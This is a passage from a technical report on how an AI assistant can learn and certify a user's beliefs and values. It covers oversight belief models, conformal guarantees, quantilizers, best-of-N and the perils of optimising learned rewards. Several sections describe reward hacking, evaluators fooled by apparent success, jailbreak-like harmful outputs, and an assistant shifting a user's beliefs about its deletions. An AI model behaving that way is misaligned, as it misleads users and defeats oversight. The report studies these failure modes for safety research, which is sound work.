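People who rate an AI system's behaviour may also be mistaken about what the system did. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed the system did. If we know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that the evaluator values grasping.

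They describe behaviour by a list of features that matter to the evaluator. For a behaviour ξ, the list λ(ξ) records how strongly each feature is really present. For an observation o, such as a video, the list ε(o) records how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. A third list, R, contains the value the evaluator places on each feature. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's feedback are then

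G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω), summed over the features ω.

A human belief model consists of the features, the rules λ and ε, and a set V of possible value lists for R. Lang and Forré assume that the whole model is known and ask whether the feedback then determines G.

Two value lists give the same feedback if their difference adds up to zero on every observation. Write E for the map from value lists to feedback, Λ for the map from value lists to true values, and ker E for the lists that E sends to zero. The remaining ambiguity about G is

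Λ(ker E ∩ V).

If this set contains only zero, the belief model is complete, and the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour. This holds if the true feature list of every behaviour is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed in. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong, but together they have to cover everything that can happen.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates computer code that may have a security vulnerability, contain syntax errors, be simple, or be valid. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a vulnerability. The feedback is compatible with any value the evaluator might place on vulnerabilities, and a system that learned from it might conclude that the evaluator likes them.

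Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 5 to valid code with the unnoticed vulnerability and −3 to valid code with the noticed one. Validity must then be worth 5 and a vulnerability −8. The first rating is still mistaken, but a system that accounts for the mistake can learn from it. Prior knowledge about the person's values can also replace a missing observation. In an example about children's stories, three ratings are enough to determine how a child values four features if her values for scariness and moral lessons are already known to be exact opposites.

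All of this depends on the belief model, which the feedback can't confirm. Lang and Forré observe that any feedback is compatible with any true values under some belief model, for example one whose only feature is "goodness". They therefore look for a weaker requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. A model that is complete and covers the true one leads to the right values, even if its features differ from the evaluator's. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

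Their method infers values from known beliefs. Ana's assistant would instead have to infer her beliefs from known values, and Tsakas's argument shows why it can't infer both from her choices alone.

### Asking the same question twice

So far, this report has assumed that each person has a settled belief, even if nobody else could identify it. Asking the same question more than once tests this assumption. In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. To make the repeats harder to notice, they shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of their features.

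Wavering on contested pairs averaged 10–18% and was widespread. In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants wavered on at least one of the six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Close calls seem to explain the wavering better than carelessness does. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the contested pairs, participants were more stable when the two scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43, though the researchers say they have no causal evidence. The evidence against carelessness comes from the second study, which asked participants to confirm each choice. They went back to change it less than 2% of the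 time. They also spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one contested pair.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions matched on 80% of pairs when the models came from two sessions of the same person, and on 73% when they came from different people. When the researchers simulated a person who followed one rule perfectly, predictions from different sessions matched on 89% of pairs. They take the difference between 89% and 80% as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the simulated person never answered randomly, and occasional random answers would also make the predictions differ, so the comparison can't distinguish a changing rule from a fixed rule with some noise.

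### Consistency as a yardstick

A person who wavers limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a question with probability s each time, independently of earlier occasions. The best predictor always guesses her usual answer and is right with probability s. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability

s² + (1 − s)².

If s = 0.86, her test–retest consistency is 76%, meaning she gives the same answer both times 76% of the time. The best predictor is right 86% of the time. Her consistency is lower because her second answer is as noisy as her first.

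Researchers who build "digital twins" of people from language models often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test–retest consistency. If Ana's consistency is 76%, a twin that is right 80% of the time scores 105%, even though a better predictor is possible. Consistency is a fair benchmark for whether a twin predicts Ana's answers as well as her own earlier answers do, but it isn't an upper limit on accuracy.

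The upper limit also depends on how her wavering is spread over the question pool. If her average consistency is c, the accuracy of the best predictor lies between c and

(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

If Ana's consistency is 80%, the best predictor's accuracy is between 80% and 89%. It is 89% if she is equally shaky on every question, and 80% if she is completely firm on 60% of the questions and answers the rest as if by tossing a coin. Two sittings over the whole pool can distinguish these cases only if the assistant knows which questions are hard for her. More sittings would help.

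A person can answer a repeated question consistently without having a stable belief. Ana may remember what she said last time, or misread the question in the same way each time. Her answers can also vary while her belief stays the same. If she steadily believes that an action has a 50% chance of causing harm, she may say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. Boerstler and colleagues make a similar point about a participant who is indifferent between two patients and chooses differently on different days, while the underlying strategy stays the same.

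Keswani and colleagues simulate two sources of inconsistency separately. With response noise, the person's values are fixed but the answers become less reliable as the options get closer. With preference noise, the values themselves vary at random. Either could make Ana depart from her usual answer 14% of the time. If her values vary from day to day, her answers to related questions should shift together, so asking several related questions in each session could help distinguish the two. In the simulations, one learner that chose its own questions still beat random questioning under response noise, but under preference noise it did so only when the noise was small.

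### When the assistant changes the answers

The assistant may also change Ana's beliefs. *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), presents a model of this by Micah Carroll and colleagues, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, the value of an action depends on the person's current cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. The designer then has to decide which preferences the system should serve, such as the ones the person had at the start or the ones they have later.

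The same choice arises for a certificate about beliefs. Suppose the assistant keeps telling Ana that its deletions are harmless, and she gradually stops expecting harm from them. A predictor that always guesses "no" for deletions becomes more accurate without using any information about her. A new random test would correctly certify its lower error rate. Comparing her answers with those she gave before she started using the assistant would show the change, but not whether the assistant had corrected a mistaken belief or given her one.

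## What do the guarantees say about actions that were never sampled?

Suppose Ana's predictor gets all 300 held-out questions right. At 95% confidence, it is wrong about at most 1% of her pool, or 100 of the 10,000 actions. Now the assistant is about to take an action it never asked her about. If the action is drawn at random from the pool, the 1% limit applies to it on average. If the action is outside the pool, the limit doesn't apply. If the assistant searched the pool for the action that looked best, only a weaker limit applies, and it gets weaker as the search gets more selective.

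### Actions the test happened to miss

Ana answered questions about 300 of the 10,000 actions, and the predictor made no mistakes on those. If it is wrong about 100 actions, all of them are among the 9,700 she never answered questions about. Its error rate on those 9,700 is then 100/9,700, or 1.03%, only slightly above the 1% rate over all 10,000.

This guarantee still holds only on average, so closing Ana's old bank account may be one of the 100 mistakes. No prior-free method can rule that out without asking her, because useful conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about her.

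### Actions the pool could not produce

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to sell some of Ana's shares, but it wrote its pool of 10,000 questions before she bought any, and no question in the pool involves shares. Imagine another woman, Dora, who gives the same answer as Ana to every question in the pool and the opposite answer to every question about shares. Whichever questions the assistant draws, it gets the same answers from both women, so anything it computes from those answers has the same probability distribution for both.

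If the assistant guesses Ana's answer about a sale correctly with probability p, it guesses Dora's correctly with probability 1 − p. One of these is at most 50%, so no method can guarantee better than 50% accuracy for both women. Prediction sets don't help either, because most would have to contain both answers, as with the woman whose answers were all the opposite of Ana's.

A certificate for the untested actions is equally uninformative. Suppose a method takes a finished predictor h and, for any person, gives a correct upper limit on h's error rate about shares with 95% probability. Consider a person who agrees with Ana on the whole pool but contradicts h on every question about shares. The error rate for this person is 100%, so any upper limit below 100% is false, and the method can give one at most 5% of the time. The method gets the same data from Ana, so it can give her a limit below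 100% at most 5% of the time too, even if h is right about all her beliefs about shares. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes a similar point about classifiers in general: for essentially any error rate, some assignment of answers to the unseen cases produces it.

The argument doesn't depend on the sample size, so it would still hold if Ana answered all 10,000 questions. It also applies to familiar actions in new circumstances. If every question about deleting a folder assumed that a backup existed, the answers provide no guarantee about deleting the same folder after the backup drive fails.

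Ana's beliefs about shares are probably related to her beliefs about money. A rule such as "she expects harm from moving more than $200" makes a prediction about a sale of shares, and that prediction may well be right. The random sample can show that the rule works for bank transfers, but extending it to shares requires an assumption about Ana.

### No free lunch

The two-person argument is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. The two answers can combine in four ways, and any pair of guesses is completely right for one combination, half right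 for two and completely wrong for one. Averaged over the four, every learning method is wrong half the time.

The same calculation applies to the 9,700 actions that Ana's test left out. She could answer the questions about them in 2^9,700 ways, and averaged over all of these, a predictor with a perfect test score is still wrong about half of the actions. This seems to contradict the 1% limit.

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over possible people for a fixed sample, while the held-out test's guarantee is about the samples the assistant might have drawn for a fixed person. Suppose a company tests the same predictor on many people whose answers are all coin tosses. The predictor is wrong about nearly half of each person's pool, so almost any certificate would be false. But it passes a test of 300 questions with probability 2^−300, so the company would practically never issue a certificate,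 and the promise of false certificates in at most 5% of tests would still hold.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) considers guarantees of this kind "backwards", because they hold Ana's unknown beliefs fixed and average over her known answers. He acknowledges that this is part of the old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. He compares a scientist who uses the learning method that does best on held-out data with one who uses the method that does worst. On data neither has seen, the second scientist predicts better in as many possible worlds as the first, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert concludes that the universal preference for held-out testing must reflect an implicit prior, although nobody has managed to write it down.

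Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that treating all worlds as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as does giving every pattern of Ana's answers the same probability. They see no reason to accept this distribution, or to think that any objective distribution over worlds exists. Wolpert agrees that the uniform distribution is only a tool. He adds that rejecting it doesn't help anyone choose a method, because choosing one requires an argument for a particular alternative.

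Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the stronger argument for the pool. The assistant doesn't need a prior over Ana's beliefs because it controls the random draw, which makes a misleading sample unlikely whatever she believes. Wolpert's objection applies in full outside the pool, because nothing there could have been drawn.

A weaker version of the theorem needs no average over worlds. It says that for every method that learns only from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a proof, which works as follows for a learner that has seen at most half of a pool of equally likely questions:

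1. Averaged over all patterns of answers, the learner is wrong on half of the questions it hasn't seen, and so on at least 25% of the pool.
2. Some pattern must be at least as bad as this average.
3. For that pattern, Markov's inequality implies that the learner's error rate is at least 10% in at least one sample out of six.

Even 5,000 answers therefore can't guarantee that the assistant will find a good predictor for every possible person. A held-out test can't guarantee this either, but it would probably reveal a bad predictor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a learning method needs a model class as well as data, and that we should judge the method by how well it does relative to that class, as in the agnostic PAC guarantee.

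### When the assistant picks the action

Suppose now that every action the assistant might take is in the pool, but that it doesn't choose at random. Write D(q) for the probability of action q in the test and U(q) for its probability in use. The density ratio U(q)/D(q) is how many times likelier the action is in use than it was in the test. The error rate in use is

err_U(h) = Σ U(q) · 1[h(q) ≠ a(q)] = Σ (U(q)/D(q)) · D(q) · 1[h(q) ≠ a(q)],

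where 1[…] is 1 if the predictor is wrong about q and 0 otherwise. Replacing each ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum, so

err_U(h) ≤ max (U(q)/D(q)) · err(h).

This bound is prior-free because the ratios depend only on how the assistant chooses questions and actions. If an action is possible in use but had no chance of appearing in the test, as with Ana's shares, the ratio is infinite and the bound sets no limit. The bound adds no chance of error beyond the certificate's, because whenever the 1% certificate is true, the inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, even one the assistant thinks of after seeing the test answers.

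If the assistant always takes the single best-looking action, that action has probability 1 in use but had probability 1/10,000 in the test, a ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the 1% error rate by that ratio gives an upper limit of 10,000%, which rules nothing out. If the assistant instead picks at random from the best-looking tenth, each of those 1,000 actions has a ratio of 10, and the limit is 10%. Counting gives the same limit, since at worst all 100 mistakes are among those 1,000 actions.

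Choosing the actions that look best tends to pick out the predictor's mistakes, so the worst case is more likely than it may seem. Suppose the predictor labels every action harmless, but Ana expects harm from 100 of them. The assistant ranks actions by how much time they appear to save her. The harmless ones would save between 0 and 10 minutes, spread evenly. The harmful ones appear to save between 0 and 20 minutes, also spread evenly, because drastic actions, such as deleting an archive instead of sorting it, often look efficient. About 50 harmful actions then outrank every harmless one.

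| How the assistant chooses | Largest density ratio | Limit on its error rate | Error rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| At random from the top half | 2 | 2% | 1.5% |
| At random from the top tenth | 10 | 10% | 5.5% |
| At random from the top 1% | 100 | none | 50% |
| The best-looking action | 10,000 | none | 100% |

A longer test lowers these limits slowly. The 3,930 clean answers that met the cap on ridiculous answers would reduce the limit for the top 1% to 5%. The assistant can check the single best-looking action by asking Ana about it, which takes one answer. Certifying that action from the random test instead takes 9,500 clean answers, because the assistant has to rule out even one mistake in the pool.

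### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a decision rule designed to limit the density ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The rule starts from a base distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share s. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

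No action becomes more than 1/s times as likely as in the base distribution. The inequality for error rates works for any non-negative cost c(q), so

average cost of the quantilizer's choice ≤ (1/s) · average cost under the base distribution.

The designer doesn't have to know how much damage each action does. If a random action from Ana's pool does $2 of damage on average that isn't reflected in the ranking, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $20 of such damage on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $200.

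Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more expected utility under this restriction. To guarantee the cost limit for every possible cost function, a rule must keep every action's ratio at or below 1/s, because otherwise all the cost could fall on an action that exceeds it. A rule then gets the most utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows until all the probability is used, which is what a quantilizer does.

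The rule rarely selects exceptional actions. If the top tenth of Ana's pool contains 1,000 similar actions, she loses little by choosing among them at random. But if one of them would save her a month of work and the rest a few minutes each, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the valuable one only once in a thousand choices. The guarantee also depends heavily on the base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges. If Ana expected harm from a tenth of the pool, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose a harmful action every time.

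Repeated choices can also cause harm that no single choice would. For example, Ana loses her photos only if the assistant deletes both copies. If the assistant makes two independent choices from the top tenth, a particular pair of actions can be 100 times as likely as in two random draws, and after ten choices the ratio for a particular sequence can reach ten billion. If the harms simply add up, the average total is still at most ten times the base level. But the questions in Ana's pool are about single actions, so her answers don't show whether the harms add up.

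The essay *when to use quantilization* describes the assumptions under which quantilizing is worthwhile. It divides an action's value into a part the designer has written down and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only be harm, and that harm is unlimited, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the harm can't exceed a fixed amount, the assistant might as well take the action that looks best, since it knows the most it can lose. If the hidden part can be either very harmful or very beneficial, only choosing at random from the base distribution gives any guarantee.

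Suppose half the actions in a pool have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of $1,000. The average is zero, but the top tenth could consist entirely of actions that cost $1,000. According to the essay, this is the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have large and complicated effects. Error rates don't have this problem, because a correct guess about one action can't cancel a wrong guess about another. The 10% limit on wrong predictions therefore holds in all three cases, but it doesn't limit how much harm the wrong predictions cause.

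Best-of-N sampling, which developers of language models often use, has a similar cap. A model writes N responses to a prompt and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. A response can be returned only if one of the N draws produces it, so it is at most N times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-10 has the same limit as choosing from the top tenth. If 1% of the model's responses are bad, best-of-10 returns a bad one at most 10% of the time, however poor the reward model is.

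### Accurate on average, but wrong about the best action

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies what happens when a system optimises a learned reward without such a cap. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state of the world, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The system first learns an estimate R̂ of the true reward, using state–action pairs from a data distribution D. It then finds a policy that is optimal for R̂.

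They measure the error of R̂ by its average distance from R over D, as a fraction of the range of R. They measure the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. For a given error ε and regret L, they call D safe if every R̂ with an error of at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L. They call it an error–regret mismatch when a low-error reward estimate leads to a high-regret policy.

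Their positive result is that if D gives every state–action pair some probability, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes D safe. In Ana's case, suppose the assistant makes one choice among 10,000 equally sampled actions, with true rewards running from 0 to 1. If the average error is ε, the errors add up to 10,000ε. The assistant can prefer an action that is worse than the best one by L only if its errors on those two actions add up to at least L, which is impossible when 10,000ε is less than L. Guaranteeing regret below 0.1 therefore requires an average error below 0.00001.

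For problems with many steps, Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range J / range R) · min D · L.

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards, J is a policy's total discounted reward, and min D is the probability of the rarest state–action pair. In Ana's one-choice problem the general bound gives 0.000007, slightly stricter than the direct calculation. The general bound is provably within a factor of √2 of the best possible. Realistic problems have so many states and actions that some pairs are extremely rare, which makes min D tiny and puts the required accuracy out of reach. Even for Ana, with a pool of 10,000 actions, certifying an error of 0.00001 with the Chernoff bound would take about 300,000 ratings, all without error.

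The negative result fixes ε first. D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D. The proof uses an R̂ that equals the true reward except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its average error is below ε because the pairs are so rare, but the bad policy is optimal under R̂. In Ana's pool, rating the worst action as the best adds at most 0.0001 to the average error. One such mistake is enough to make the worst action optimal, and an allowance of 1% has room for 100 of them.

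The two results are consistent because the accuracy ε that is needed depends on the distribution D. Some ε is enough for any fixed D that covers everything, but no single ε is enough for all distributions.

Choosing a better data distribution may not help. Suppose Ana would badly regret any of 101 actions. However the assistant samples its questions, at least one of these actions has a probability below 1%, so a reward estimate with a 1% average error can rank it first. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that every distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε high-regret policies that share no state–action pairs. They also show that a distribution D is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, but computing these inequalities requires knowing the true reward.

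### Staying close to a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, includes a safeguard against this. It penalises the new policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before this training. The policy maximises

average of R̂ − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover everything, and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward with the same penalty, then a small enough error in R̂ guarantees lower regret than the reference policy has. As before, the necessary error may be impractically small.

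They also prove that for any fixed ε and any λ, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to everything a worst possible policy would do. The optimal policy for a single choice shows why:

π(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(R̂(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large enough mistaken reward can overcome any penalty, and if the action is rare, the mistake hardly affects the average error.

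Suppose the reference policy picks each of Ana's 10,000 actions with equal probability, and R̂ is correct for every action except the worst, which deserves 0. With λ = 0.1, a mistaken reward of 2.14 makes the assistant choose the worst action at least 90% of the time while adding only 0.02% to the average error. With λ = 1, the mistaken reward must be about 12.4, which adds 0.12%. With λ = 10, it must be about 115, and the average error exceeds 1%. But with a penalty that strong, a correct reward of 1 makes an action only about 1.1 times as likely as a reward of 0, so the assistant learns almost nothing from Ana's preferences.

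This construction requires learned rewards above the true maximum. If the designer clips every learned reward to between 0 and 1, no action's density ratio exceeds e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.5, that limit is 7.4, so actions that make up 1% of the reference policy's choices make up at most 7.4% of the new policy's. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which is too high to give any protection.

RLHF usually learns rewards from comparisons, so Fluri and colleagues also measure error by how well R̂ predicts which response people choose, and the same problem remains. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, at least one response has a low true reward and a low enough probability under the reference policy. They expect language models to meet this condition because a model assigns nearly all its probability to a tiny fraction of possible responses. In their example, a chatbot learns to refuse dangerous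 requests, but the training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model can rate those answers highly while its error barely increases, and the chatbot may then learn to give them.

Other penalties control the density ratio more directly. Let C be the average density ratio over the actions in use. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

err_U(h) ≤ √(C · err(h)),

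which is useful when only a few rarely used actions have very high ratios. A chi-squared penalty limits C, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of the ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a policy's improvement in true reward is at least its learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. A system that maximises this lower limit avoids ending up worse than the base policy. But there are problems in which better policies exist and yet none raises the limit above zero, so the system may gain nothing.

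No choice of penalty removes the underlying limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any selection method, there are rewards for which it falls short of some comparison policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²),

where C is now the comparison policy's average density ratio, which must be allowed to reach at least 16, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy. With ε = 0.01, an assistant that wants to match a policy choosing uniformly from the top 1% of Ana's pool can fall short by 0.025. If it wants to match the single best action, C is 10,000 and the shortfall can be 0.25, a quarter of the whole range of rewards. More computation doesn't reduce it.

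### How realistic are the worst cases?

The constructions all put the mistakes where they do the most damage. Fluri and colleagues call a distribution unsafe if even one harmful R̂ fits the data, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce such an R̂. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He offers the theorems as one possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

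Experiments suggest that the problem is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained policies in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision trees. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to make increasingly inaccurate substitutes, then optimised each substitute with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward reached a peak and then fell. The frequency might be quite different in much larger environments, and for rewards learned from people, because the errors in those rewards aren't random mixtures.

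Language models show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues used best-of-N with an imperfect reward model on grade-school math problems. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers stayed high. Accuracy didn't fall this way with their alternative, which uses a chi-squared penalty.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more positive about best-of-N. They point out that with a well-chosen N, it mostly outperformed the more complicated alternative in those experiments, in either quality or number of samples. They also prove that it is optimal if we measure success by how often people prefer the result to an ordinary response, and measure the reward model by how often it ranks pairs correctly. But even by this standard, too large an N makes the results worse, so they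 propose a penalised version that avoids the decline.

The right amount of selection therefore depends on where the reward model's mistakes are. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. An assistant could look for that point by picking actions from the top half, the top tenth and the top 1% of Ana's pool, but it would need her answers about the actions picked at each level. Only about three of her original 300 answers are about actions in the top 1%.

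## What has to be added to cover new actions?

Ana's answers about 300 random actions guarantee nothing about selling shares, and very little about whichever action looks best to the assistant. To cover these cases, the assistant needs to know exactly how its future choices will differ from the test, get more answers from Ana while it works, or rely on assumptions about Ana or the world.

### Reweighting old answers

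Suppose a tenth of Ana's pool involves money, but next month half of the assistant's actions will. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for this by weighting each calibration answer by its density ratio, which here is its topic's share of next month's actions divided by that topic's share of the pool. A question about money gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other question gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so one money question counts as much as nine questions on other topics.

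With this shift, the new question's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the 100. But if we know the 100 questions and answers without knowing which one is new, the chance that it is a particular one is proportional to that question's weight. To decide whether a possible answer belongs in the prediction set, the assistant computes the answer's score s and then

p = (w_new + Σ w_i · 1[s_i ≥ s]) / (w_new + Σ w_i),

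where w_i and s_i are the weight and score of calibration question i. For 90% coverage, it keeps the answer if p is above 0.1. With equal weights, this is the same as the earlier rule based on ranks.

If 10 of the 99 calibration questions are about money, the weights for a new money question add up to 104.4, including 5 for the new question itself. The assistant can rule out an answer only if the calibration questions that score at least as high as that answer have a total weight of no more than 5.4. A single calibration question about money weighs 5, so one surprising answer about money nearly reaches that limit.

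The method gives 90% coverage on average for next month's questions if Ana's answer to any given question doesn't change and the assistant knows the density ratios. A question with more than a tenth of the total weight always gets both answers in its set, so questions with high ratios need many more calibration answers. The calibration weights average about 1, so to avoid this the assistant needs about nine times as many calibration questions as the density ratio. That means 90 questions for a ratio of 10, and 90,000 for the single best-looking action, which has a ratio of 10,000. The ratio for selling shares is infinite, so the set contains both answers however many questions Ana has answered.

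Before it sees the calibration answers, the assistant also has to fix the rule it will use to choose actions. If it tries many rules on those answers and keeps the boldest one that looks safe, it will tend to pick one whose true risk is higher than the sample estimate.

### How far can the assistant depart from a safe policy?

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for making this choice without the bias. It starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, the level the user tolerates. It also takes an optimised policy π, which is expected to give better results but which nobody has tested. π can come from any training method. The loss can be any number from 0 to B. For Ana, it could be 1 if she expects an action to cause harm and 0 otherwise.

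The method limits the optimised policy by clipping it:

π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β · π₀(a)).

It then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the optimised one. Averaging the losses in data the safe policy has already produced, each multiplied by its density ratio, π_β(a)/π₀(a), gives an estimate of the average loss at any β.

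The assistant doesn't know which actions Ana will object to, but it can calculate the ratio exactly because both policies are its own. It then chooses β as follows:

1. Draw actions from the safe policy and record the loss of each.
2. Starting from the smallest β, weight each loss by π_β(a)/π₀(a). Add one imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst loss, B, to allow for the next action.
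3. If the weighted average is at most α, try a larger β. At the first β that fails, stop and go back to the last one that passed.
4. Act by rejection sampling, which means proposing actions from one of the policies and accepting each with a probability that makes the accepted ones follow π_β.

The search goes from small β to large because the average loss can rise and fall as β grows. A policy is acceptable only if every more cautious one has also passed.

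Suppose 10% of the safe policy's actions and 70% of the optimised policy's are drastic, and the rest are routine. Ana expects harm from 1% of the routine actions and 20% of the drastic ones, so she objects to 2.9% of the safe policy's actions and 14.3% of the optimised policy's. She tolerates up to 10%. If the assistant knew all this, it could raise β to 2.7, and 47% of its actions would be drastic.

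But the assistant has only 300 answers. Suppose she objects to 3 of 270 routine actions and 6 of 30 drastic ones. The imaginary action then makes the assistant stop at a β of about 2.05, where drastic actions make up 41% of its choices and she objects to 8.7% of all its choices.

Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration observation replaces another. If a replacement changes β by 1% on average, Ana's limit is 10.9% instead of 10%. Small samples can make β less stable than that. In the example, a seventh objection to a drastic action would lower it from 2.05 to 1.63. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These take too long to compute when the system goes through many rounds of improvement, so the researchers approximate them.

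The method requires a policy that is safe at level α, exact action probabilities for both policies, and situations like those in which the safe policy gathered its data. It doesn't require a model of Ana or a guess about how strongly to penalise departures from the safe policy. If the safe policy never sells shares, π₀ is zero for that action, and so is the clipped policy. The method therefore lets the assistant choose more boldly among actions the safe policy sometimes takes, but it doesn't let the assistant take new ones.

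Three tests of the method used problems with artificial constraints. In the first, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The method kept forbidden choices to the 20% target while the program's predictions improved, sometimes ending up better than without the limit. In the second, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In the third, an optimisation problem, the method stayed well below the 40% limit, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried. These results show that the control works, but at levels of risk that Ana would never accept for her savings.

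### New people instead of new actions

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study the similar-sounding problem of deciding who should get a treatment while limiting the probability that a person gets it and is worse off for it. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't.

The method solves this with data from a randomised experiment in which every outcome is good or bad. Anyone the treatment would harm has a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it. So the method flags treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good ones. This includes everyone the treatment would harm, whichever group they are in, but also many people it wouldn't harm.

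A model ranks people by how promising they are for treatment, and each new person gets a p-value. In the simplest version this is

p = (1 + number of flagged people who look at least as promising) / (1 + number of people in the calibration sample).

The method treats the new person if p is at most α. With 99 calibration people and a limit of 2.5%, it treats someone only if at most one flagged person looks at least as promising as they do. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the method miss many people who would benefit.

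Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They counted an outcome as good if a person's belief score ended below 50 out of 100. This happened for 27.4% of people who had the conversation and 10.0% of those who talked with the model about a neutral topic. By a cautious estimate, treating all 667 people in the test group would have harmed 3.9% of them. The method treated 605 of them, which lowered the estimated harm to 2.47%, just under the 2.5% limit. The estimated share of good outcomes fell only from 27.4% to 25.4%.

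This guarantee covers new people drawn from the same population, all facing the same treatment. A company could use it to decide which customers should get automatic file clean-up, but not to decide whether its assistant may sell shares. If the new people come from a different population, the method multiplies the weights by the density ratio between the two populations. The company must know this ratio, as well as the probability with which each person in the experiment got the treatment. If it has to estimate either of these, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples.

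### Asking when the experts disagree

Reweighting can't help with actions that the pool could never produce. Another approach is to let the questions come in any order, without random sampling, and have the assistant abstain whenever it can't be sure of Ana's answer. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Arbital describes in its note on reliable prediction, the learner either makes a prediction or says that it doesn't know and then learns the answer. Its predictions must be within ε of a good prediction.

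The learner starts with a set of experts, which are candidate rules for predicting Ana. Suppose it has four, and one of them is always right:

- A expects her to say "harm" if the action deletes a file with no backup.
- B expects it if the action moves more than $200.
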